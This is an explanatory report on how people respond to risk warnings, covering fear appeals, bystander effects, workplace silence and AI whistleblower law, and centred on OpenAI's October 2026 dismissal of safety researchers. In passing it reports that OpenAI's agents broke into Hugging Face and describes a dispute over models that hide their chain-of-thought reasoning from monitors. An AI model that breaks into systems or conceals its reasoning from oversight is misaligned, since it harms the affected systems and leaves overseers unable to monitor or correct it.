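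*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with over 27,000 people. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 on a mixture of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those without one. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones.

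The comparison between 0.43 and 0.21 is imperfect because the two figures come from different experiments. Messages that recommended a single act, such as a vaccination, also scored 0.43, and messages that recommended a repeated act, such as regular exercise, scored 0.21. If efficacy statements were more common in messages about single acts, part of their apparent benefit may come from the request being easier.

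### The dispute over efficacy

Researchers agree fairly widely that efficacy helps, but disagree about what happens without it. Witte's model implies that a frightening message without efficacy should achieve nothing or backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues, however, found that messages without efficacy statements still had a positive effect, and identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

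In 2013, Peters, Ruiter and Kok analysed a much smaller set of experiments that measured what people did. They found that threatening messages had no significant overall effect on behaviour, but worked better where efficacy was high. Kok and others argued in 2018 that fear appeals are effective only in very rare cases, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on that paper. The sceptics are right that few studies observe behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, and only one had measured whether people got vaccinated. That study found that adding a fear appeal made no difference.

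Experiments that varied the threat at different levels of efficacy should settle the matter, but their results conflict. These five experiments are from the data of Tannenbaum and colleagues, and each figure is the effect of making the message more threatening.

| Subject | People in each comparison | Effect with low or no efficacy information | Effect with high efficacy information |
|---|---|---|---|
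| Giving up smoking | About 277 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Using condoms | 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Seeking help for bulimia | 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Tetanus vaccination | About 46 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Exercise | 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

The smoking study is by far the largest and fits Witte's model well. The tetanus and exercise studies do not fit it at all, perhaps because people already knew that vaccines work and that they were able to take a walk, even when the message didn't say so.

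Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kind of efficacy information matters. Across 158 comparisons, messages stating that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether it works. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). This contradicts the usual advice that a warning needs both statements. But only one experiment in their data varied the two independently, and about half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22, who may already be confident that they can do things like use a condom or brush their teeth.

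The average effect also varied by subject, from 0.55 for messages about cancer to 0.27 for smoking and 0.06 for environmental and social problems. By the formula above, an effect of 0.06 raises the number who act from ten in 100 to about eleven. Eighty per cent of this literature concerns health, but AI hazards that threaten everyone at once are more like pollution than cancer, so the encouraging averages probably overstate what a warning about AI would achieve. The environmental effect may be weak because a single household's recycling hardly affects the problem. If so, people who doubt that the recommended action would help are right.

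Defensiveness appears to be a modest cause of inaction. Psychologists can reduce it by asking people to reflect on values important to them before reading a threatening message. Harris, Epton and colleagues pooled 144 tests of this technique in *The Impact of Self-Affirmation on Health-Behavior Change* and found small but reliable benefits. The benefits would probably be larger if defensiveness were the main obstacle to acting on warnings.

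OpenAI's first notice about Astra described a serious threat and gave the public no action to take, a combination that Witte's model predicts will lead to avoidance. Experimental results conflict too much to assume that the notice had this effect. People's beliefs about AI risk can change. Among 89 people who attended a Harvard event about a book predicting human extinction from AI, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The survey covered beliefs and priorities but not what attendees did afterwards.

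### When the information is about you

Every experiment in the analysis by Sheeran and colleagues had made people feel more at risk, but publishing a disclosure may not. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, reviewed trials that simply told people their chance of getting a disease such as lung cancer or diabetes, estimated from their own DNA, and recorded what they did.

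Before the review, researchers had made three competing predictions about how people would respond to learning their genetic risks. The news might motivate them more than a general warning would. It might discourage them, since genetic risk can seem like fate. Or it might make little difference, because perceived risk has only a small influence on habits.

The 18 trials support the last prediction. Telling people their genetic risk had no significant effect on whether they quit smoking, exercised more or improved their diet, though the result for diet was borderline. It also didn't make them anxious or depressed. There was little sign of fatalism, since people told they carried a risky gene did not clearly behave differently from those told they didn't.

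These results do not rule out a useful effect. For smoking, people given a DNA result had 0.92 times the comparison group's odds of quitting, with a margin of error from 0.63 to 1.35. Assuming that 20 per cent of the comparison group quit, the figure for those given a DNA result could be anywhere from 14 to 25 per cent. Hollands and colleagues rated most of the evidence as low in quality. In many trials the comparison group also received advice or another kind of risk estimate, so these trials measure what a DNA result adds to ordinary advice. Relatives of people with Crohn's disease, for example, all got help with giving up smoking, and only some also got a genetic result.

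Families in Bangladesh responded far more strongly to tests of their own wells than smokers did to genetic tests, perhaps because many of the families could walk to a better well. A genetic test gives a smoker another reason to quit but doesn't make quitting easier. More detail about a danger, including the detail in a system card, does not make the danger easier to respond to.

### Waiting for someone else to move

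Even people who accept a warning and know what to do may hold back when others have received it too. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley left students in a room filling in questionnaires while smoke came through a vent in the wall. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups. If each of the three had behaved like a student on their own, the figure should have been

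1 − 0.25³ = 98%

The gap is very large, although the exact figure is unreliable because there were only eight groups. Each student tried to look calm while working out whether the smoke was dangerous, and took the others' calm faces as a sign that it wasn't. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where people privately share a doubt but each assumes from the others' behaviour that nobody else has it.

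A companion experiment removed the faces. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard one speaker apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought that they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. When they believed that four others were listening, 31 per cent did. Here the likely reason is that each student felt less responsible. Yet if five real listeners had each had a 31 per cent chance of helping, and had decided independently, the chance that at least one of them would act is

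1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%

which is almost the same as for a single listener. Shared responsibility made each person less likely to act without necessarily leaving the victim worse off. Groups do much worse when people can watch one another do nothing.

If a company tells 500 employees at a meeting that its new model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and nobody asks a question, everyone may leave thinking that their colleagues are satisfied. If the employees instead received the same announcement at their own desks, several might write back with concerns, even if most assumed that somebody else would.

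### Silence at work

In a workplace, unlike in Latané and Darley's waiting room, colleagues meet again the next day and one of them is usually in charge. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that silence can become a feature of a whole organisation. In their account, it starts with managers who dislike negative feedback and believe that they know best. Employees notice how these managers treat bad news, compare impressions, and conclude that raising a problem is risky and pointless. Managers then hear few complaints and take that as proof that all is well.

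Their paper was theoretical, but a later interview study by the same researchers and Patricia Hewlin (2003) gave it some support. Of 40 employees in several industries, 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. About a quarter said that speaking up would have made no difference. Others feared punishment (see "How fear for income and career affects acting on a known risk"). A sample of 40 is too small to show how common each reason is, and the study relied on participants' memories.

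People may also bring the habit of silence with them. Detert and Edmondson (2011) identified five unspoken rules about talking to superiors:

- Don't criticise something that the boss helped to create.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't speak up in front of the boss's own superiors.
- Don't embarrass the boss in public.
- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

Employees who believed more strongly in these rules were more likely to stay silent. People can learn such rules in earlier jobs, or even at school, so they may stay silent under a manager who has never punished anyone for speaking up.

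The rule that people need solid data before speaking up is especially unhelpful at an AI developer. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. An engineer who waits for proof before mentioning an odd result withholds the kind of evidence that such decisions depend on.

The belief that speaking up is futile resembles low response efficacy in Witte's model, but it concerns how other people will react rather than whether a vaccine or a filter works. This belief can also be accurate. Golman and colleagues cite several studies in which managers avoided arguments against decisions they were already leaning towards. An employee who thinks it is futile to tell such a manager is not biased, and would do better to tell someone else.

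### The belief that AI cannot be stopped

People outside the companies can feel the same futility about AI development as a whole. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, found that industry witnesses frequently suggested that the technology's development was unavoidable. It connects this idea to a remark by Senator Richard Blumenthal, who knew that some experts had called for a pause in AI development but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study argues that belief in inevitability makes a legislator's job easier, since nobody has to oppose something that will happen anyway.

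This interpretation rests on public statements, which can't show that the witnesses changed anyone's mind. Blumenthal may simply have counted the votes. He had not given up on regulation either, since he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for AI developers in September 2023. Still, if enough legislators expect a pause to fail, none of them will spend effort on it, and it will fail for that reason, even though together they could have made it succeed.

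### When doing nothing is a reasonable decision

Someone who does nothing after a warning may face none of these barriers. She may have studied the evidence and concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the risk is small. For example, a reader of the Astra system card could point out that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

She may also have worked out that acting isn't worth it for her. Suppose that a campaign would take $1,000 worth of her time and has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an attack that would cost each of 100 million people $100 (all invented figures). The expected benefit to the whole country is

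0.000001 × 100,000,000 × $100 = $10,000

Her own share is a hundredth of a cent, so she should campaign only if she counts everyone's losses and not just her own. An organisation that pooled many people's efforts might make campaigning more worthwhile on either calculation, by making it easier for each person to take part or by raising the chance of success.

Employees of AI developers face a harder version of this choice, because staying in the job can be a way of acting. Suppose an engineer believes she has a 10 per cent chance of getting a safeguard adopted if she stays and a 3 per cent chance if she resigns in protest. If those estimates are right and nothing else is at stake, she should stay. But the 10 per cent depends on her pressing for the safeguard, so she can't use it to justify staying if she never raises the issue. Her salary also gives her a motive to overestimate her chance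 of succeeding from inside the company.

An observer may not be able to tell whether people who ignore a warning have good reasons not to act or are held back by a psychological barrier. One way to find out is to keep the danger the same and change something else. For example, if employees express far more concern in an anonymous poll than at a meeting, they didn't stay silent at the meeting because they thought the risk was low. Similarly, people who begin to act once they learn of a step that works were not indifferent before.

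The opposite test is to change the facts and see whether the decision changes. Someone who declines a Huntington's test because nothing can be done about the disease should want the test if an effective treatment appears, while someone who dreads the answer may still refuse. The engineer can test herself by writing down which safeguard she is pursuing, when she expects the company to adopt it, and what she will do if it doesn't. If the date passes without the safeguard and she finds a new reason to stay, she should doubt that the safeguard was her reason for staying.

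## How fear for income and career affects acting on a known risk

Anyone who objects to a hazard at work may put their salary at risk, including an AI engineer who presses her company for a safeguard. She can also ask for more money, leave, or carry on as before. Researchers have studied these choices mainly among chemical workers, who earned far less than AI engineers but also had to weigh the danger they were warned about against their pay.

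### Asking for more pay, or leaving

In *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) showed warning labels to more than 300 workers at four chemical plants. Each worker saw one label and imagined that the substance on it was about to replace the chemicals they normally used. The substances were asbestos, TNT, an eye irritant found in tear gas, and sodium bicarbonate (baking soda).

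Workers who got the baking soda label thought their jobs would become safer and asked for no extra pay. Those who got one of the other labels expected more danger and wanted higher wages, and many said they would probably quit. The situation was hypothetical, and people are more likely to say they will resign than to actually resign.

In earlier research that the 1984 paper cites, Viscusi found that workers who saw their jobs as risky earned extra pay for the risk. Many had taken their jobs without fully understanding the danger, learned about it from experience, and quit if the wage didn't make up for it.

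In an article for the Cato Institute, Viscusi disputes the idea that workers either don't know the risks of their jobs or are trapped in them by pensions and a lack of alternatives. His evidence is better on the first point, since workers' beliefs about risk do follow accident rates in their industries. But workers can learn about accidents by seeing colleagues get hurt, which doesn't work for a cancer that appears twenty years later. On the second point, higher average pay for risky work doesn't show that every worker could find something safer.

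*Workers at Risk* (1984), by Dorothy Nelkin and Michael Brown, collects interviews with people who worked with chemicals. Many worried about their exposure but stayed because they needed the job. Some kept quiet for fear of being seen as troublemakers, and others treated the hazard as part of the work. The interviews can't show how common each attitude was, but they do show that people can understand and believe a warning and still stay in the job.

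When a worker gets a pay rise for handling a hazardous solvent, or resigns over it, the hazard remains. The next worker handles the same solvent, although an employer who has to keep paying extra may eventually replace the solvent. This indirect pressure is weak for AI. A developer can pay an engineer more to work on a dangerous model, but the extra pay does not protect the hospital patients the model puts at risk, and it gives her more to lose by objecting.

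### Coming to believe that the job is safe

George Akerlof and William Dickens proposed in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982) that workers may also respond to a dangerous job by deciding that it is safe. Their motive is to keep thinking of themselves as sensible, since a sensible person would not take a needlessly dangerous job. The paper cites benzene workers who denied that they were handling anything harmful.

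In the model, a worker takes a hazardous job and can choose, within limits, what to believe about the danger. If she believes the job is dangerous, she lives with fear. She can later buy safety equipment, but she won't if she has persuaded herself that she doesn't need it. She adopts the comforting belief if the relief is worth more to her than the protection she gives up.

Suppose that she has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost her $50,000, an expected loss of $5,000, and that equipment costing $3,000 would prevent it (all invented figures). Buying it would save her $2,000 on average. But she will buy it only if she believes that the chance of an accident is at least

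$3,000 ÷ $50,000 = 6%

A worker who would pay more than $2,000 to be rid of her fear does better by believing the job is safe and going without safety equipment. Akerlof and Dickens conclude that a law requiring the equipment can make such workers better off, even if they knew the risk when they took the job.

If they are right, a warning should work better on a job applicant than on someone who has worked at the company for ten years, because the applicant has no past decision to defend. An AI developer's staff could also have a financial reason to believe its models are safe, but many of them plainly don't believe it. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, posted in September 2026 that he was at OpenAI and thought AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. People in his position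 may feel less need to deny the danger if they believe their work reduces it. That belief may be true, but wanting to keep the job also gives them a reason to hold it.

### Towns with one employer

A whole town can depend on a hazardous industry. Miners in Asbestos, Quebec, went on strike in 1949, partly over the dust they breathed. Yet the community kept defending the mineral for decades as evidence of its dangers accumulated, as Jessica van Horssen recounts in *A Town Called Asbestos* (2016). Local leaders supported a plan to revive the mine as late as 2012. Residents voted to rename the town in 2020, after the mine had closed for good.

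This fits Akerlof and Dickens's model but is weak evidence for it, because the mining company had hidden medical findings from its workers. Residents also had a reason to keep quiet even if they accepted the danger. In a town with one employer, a complaint can threaten neighbours' wages and house values, so the person who complains may lose friends as well as a job.

San Francisco has many other employers, so an AI engineer who speaks out doesn't endanger her neighbours' livelihoods in the same way. But most of her colleagues probably own shares in the company, and those shares could lose value if her warning delays a profitable model.

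### The price of speaking

An employee who is deciding whether to raise a concern can compare what she might achieve with what she might lose. It is worth speaking if

chance that speaking helps × value of the change > chance of retaliation × loss

Suppose that she has a 30 per cent chance of losing $2 million in pay and shares. Her expected loss is

0.30 × $2,000,000 = $600,000

If the law guaranteed that she would recover half of what she lost, the expected loss would fall to $300,000. A legal remedy is rarely guaranteed, though. If she had only an even chance of winning her case, the figure would be

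0.30 × ($2,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000,000) = $450,000

The table shows the lowest chance of success that makes speaking up worthwhile for her, assuming she would pay $3 million of her own money to have the change made.

| Legal remedy | Expected loss | Chance of success she needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | 20% |
| Half the loss, with an even chance of winning | $450,000 | 15% |
| Half the loss, guaranteed | $300,000 | 10% |

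All of these figures are invented, and few people would give up $3 million for strangers. Someone who would give up $300,000 should stay silent in all three cases, because even certain success would not be worth more to her than the expected loss. The change might still be worth billions to the public. Guilt about staying silent would also make speaking more attractive to some employees. If an employee believes her managers won't listen, the left side is close to zero, so protecting her from retaliation will make little difference.

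### When the loss gets smaller

If fear of losing income keeps employees quiet, more of them should speak up when losing a job costs them less. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested this in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), using changes in unemployment benefits. Higher benefits reduce the income people lose when they are out of work, whatever the reason. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with OSHA.

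The design is useful because states don't usually raise unemployment benefits to encourage whistleblowing. Its main weakness is that states may raise them when the local economy is changing in other ways. The result is also hard to extend to AI. California has long capped its benefit at $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total. That could cover a warehouse worker's rent during a job search, but it would hardly matter to someone with $2 million at stake.

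Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. From the 1970s onwards, courts in many states made exceptions for dismissals that offend public policy, such as firing someone for reporting a danger. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, by Johnson, who studied OSHA's press releases, with Daniel Schwab and Patrick Koval, compared workplaces with and without these exceptions, which states adopted at different times. It found that injuries fell where workers had gained protection.

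This is stronger evidence than a rise in complaints, since complaints can increase without making anyone safer. But it doesn't show that workers used the protection. Employers may have fixed hazards because they knew workers could now report them, much as they seem to have done after OSHA's press releases.

Another approach is to pay people who report wrongdoing. The federal False Claims Act lets someone who exposes fraud against the government keep part of the money the government recovers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where rewards are common because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may explain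 some of the gap, but the gap is large.

In the same study, 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee involved that person reporting that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties significantly changed. This figure doesn't apply to everyone who raises a concern, because the study covers only frauds that became public and so leaves out problems that a manager quietly fixed.

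Rewards would be difficult to apply to dangerous AI capabilities because they are usually paid out of a penalty, and a company may not be breaking any law by building a model that can attack hospitals. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and offers no reward. A reward of 30 per cent, the top rate in the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reporting financial misconduct, would give the employee $300,000 from the maximum penalty for one violation. That is half the expected loss in the example, and she would get it only if the state won.

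### What an AI employee stands to lose

AI developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, which employees earn gradually. Someone who loses her job generally forfeits the shares she hasn't yet earned. She may also have trouble selling the shares she has earned, since a private company can restrict who sells and when.

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He understood that he could lose the shares he had already earned if he refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts their value at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo has said that they made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He refused to sign. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI backed down, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that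 the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so.

If Altman was right, the chance of losing the money was smaller than it looked. But Kokotajlo had to decide before Altman said so, based on documents that threatened the loss. His case became public because he refused to sign. Employees who signed had promised not to criticise OpenAI, so outsiders cannot reliably tell how many people kept a concern to themselves because of the agreement.

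Confidentiality agreements create a similar problem for people who are still employed. An engineer who wants to explain why a model is dangerous may have to describe its design or a test result, which the company may treat as secret. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from approaching even the federal government. Grassley sponsors the bill that would protect them, so his office has an interest in stressing the problem, but Kokotajlo's case shows that the problem is real.

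Immigrants who lose their jobs may lose the right to stay in the country as well as their income. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If they have to leave, a court award of back pay two years later won't restore the time they lost in the United States.

Only a few companies train frontier models, and all of them guard their designs closely. A researcher fired by one for mishandling information may therefore struggle to get hired by another, whether or not the accusation was fair. Safety nonprofits are an alternative, but someone who moves to one usually gives up both the shares and direct influence over the models.

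### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

The background was a dispute about how much outsiders should see. OpenAI can monitor its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works on a problem. Balesni and Korbak wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide more of this reasoning. Korbak also argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access for its investigation. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual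 property.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse the agents' logs. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

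OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it has not published the details. The researchers deny leaking anything. They gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and in posts and interviews.

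| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with an outside group through channels the company had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He removed company secrets before sharing a proposal, and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt |
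| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, which may be true, but they also erase the record that could have shown who was telling the truth.

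Some evidence favours OpenAI's account. All three researchers had posted about the dangers of AI in the weeks before, and Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. Wang had signed a petition for slower development, but hundreds of her OpenAI colleagues had signed it too, so the petition can't explain why the company picked these three. AI companies also have a legitimate reason to protect their model designs. Anthropic has invited METR's staff to work inside the company, but tells its own employees not to share such designs with them.

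Other facts make the researchers' account plausible. Korbak and Balesni had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company, and both were campaigning for limits on how it could build its models. All three researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak and colleagues also say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders can't tell how much of each is true without seeing the policies and the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

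Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sought some of that information in a letter of 29 October, described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

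The firings could silence other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. If an employee with $2 million at stake used to see a 5 per cent chance of losing it by talking to an outside expert, and now sees a 15 per cent chance, her expected loss has risen from $100,000 to $300,000. Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI could check his claim by comparing how many concerns staff raised before and after the firings.

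Earlier dismissals left similar doubts. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. She denied the discrimination. OpenAI's account may have been accurate each time, but employees who see only the public statements cannot tell whether it was.

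### Can well-paid staff afford to speak?

AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, so they may be able to afford the risk of losing their jobs. A Houston refinery worker who lost his job could lose his house, while an OpenAI researcher could live on her savings for years. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI staff had sold $6.6 billion worth of shares, so some of them have a great deal of cash.

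The objection depends on how much else the person owns. Suppose that two employees each have a 30 per cent chance of losing $2 million. One has $2.5 million in total, including the shares at risk, and the other has $20 million. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, for the first employee the gamble is as good as having, for certain,

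2.5^0.7 × 0.5^0.3 ≈ $1.54 million

She would therefore pay about $960,000 to avoid the risk, well above her expected loss of $600,000. By the same calculation, the second employee would pay about $620,000, so he can treat the risk almost as an ordinary expense.

Kokotajlo had 85 per cent of his family's wealth in OpenAI shares, so he was closer to the first employee, as are many recent recruits. The objection applies better to senior staff who have already sold shares worth millions. Even they would lose more than money. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was "much more than a job" to them, and someone who has spent years trying to make AI safe may care more about losing access to the models than about losing the salary.

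High pay could also make the protections that worked for other employees less effective. The studies of unemployment benefits and dismissal law mostly concern people who needed their next wage, and nobody has run a comparable study on people with large shareholdings. AI staff would probably respond to protection too, but it would have to cover their shares.

### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws that cover private employers protect people who report that a company has broken the law, but as Sayidali and colleagues point out, many of the worst risks from frontier AI are not illegal. Three sets of rules deal with AI more directly, though one is still a bill.

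| | SB 53 (California) | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | For the AI Act, since August 2026 | No |
| People it covers | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Present and former workers, contractors, trainees and job applicants | Present and former employees and contractors |
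| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | The company or the authorities, and the public in some circumstances | The company or the federal government |

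SB 53 defines "covered employee" narrowly. The definition probably includes someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but not a product designer who notices an alarming result in a shared document. California's general whistleblower law protects that designer only if the danger she reports also breaks the law.

Protection also depends on the size of the danger. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an engineer believes that a model could shut down one hospital and kill ten people, that risk falls below the threshold. The federal bill has no such minimum, and federal law already protects government employees who report dangers under a similar standard. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues,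 who campaign for stronger protection, consider it the best proposal so far.

European law protects a wider range of people. An employer that dismisses someone after they make a report must show that it had another reason, and people can go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But much of the industry's research staff works in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can report to a European regulator, but she would struggle to use European employment law to get her job back.

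None of these rules clearly covers what happened at OpenAI. The three researchers' work probably made them covered employees under SB 53, and they might have a claim if their internal warnings contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. But the company's complaint seems to be about contact with outsiders, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists independent researchers among the people employees can safely report to.

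The federal bill has support from both parties but has moved slowly since Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither version passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to start again. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the new Democratic majorities will probably press for AI safety laws, but the outcome is uncertain under a divided government.

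A House draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that the draft would override state rules on AI development for three years. Depending on the final wording, it might replace SB 53's protections as well as add new ones.

### Reporting inside the company

An employee risks less by going to her own company first than by going to the press, and the company can act at once. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously. The company must update the person monthly on what it is doing about the report, and share such reports with its officers and directors quarterly. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over Kokotajlo's shares.

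Anonymity lowers the chance of retaliation, but less in a small team. If only four people saw a test result, their manager can probably guess who reported it. A reporting channel also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two employees told OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

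Companies could reduce the risk staff take in speaking to outsiders by stating clearly what they may share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for such rules. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which is one example, Anthropic employees are supposed to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, including model designs. The exceptions may keep important information from METR, but an Anthropic engineer who wants to discuss a worrying test result with METR can at least check the list before she risks her job.

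## What AI company employees have done with what they know

Employees of AI companies who learned of a danger have raised it with managers, signed open letters, talked to journalists, resigned, or stayed to work on safety. Outsiders can count signatures and public resignations fairly well, but they rarely see the concerns employees raise internally.

### Concerns raised inside the company

An internal warning usually becomes public only when it fails. For example, two employees warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring, and their warning became public after the Hugging Face breach. If the executives had fixed the monitoring, there might have been no breach and no news story about the warning.

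The same problem affects *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps staff who want to report dangers. All six of its named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside. Jack Poulson, for instance, spent about a month asking Google to explain Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, before he resigned. These cases can't show how often internal reporting works, because someone whose manager listened would have had no reason to go outside and so would not be in the collection.

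### Two open letters

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have only weak obligations to share what they know, and use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from speaking. Of the five current employees who signed, the four at OpenAI withheld their names, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his.

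The letter asked companies for four commitments, and by late 2026 employees had gained parts of them.

| What the signatories asked for | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no threats to shares already earned | OpenAI backed down after press reports about its agreements |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | SB 53 requires an anonymous channel inside the company, but no independent body |
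| A culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic post openly about extinction. OpenAI's dismissals in October left the limits unclear |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed | European law protects some public disclosures. SB 53 and the federal bill do not list the public or the press among the recipients |

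It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. AIWI claims in one place that the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement, influenced SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill. Elsewhere it makes the safer statement that the direct link is unknown.

Two years later a much larger group signed a milder letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatures on launch day, 28 July 2026, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267 (24 per cent) were anonymous, compared with four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 letter. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324.

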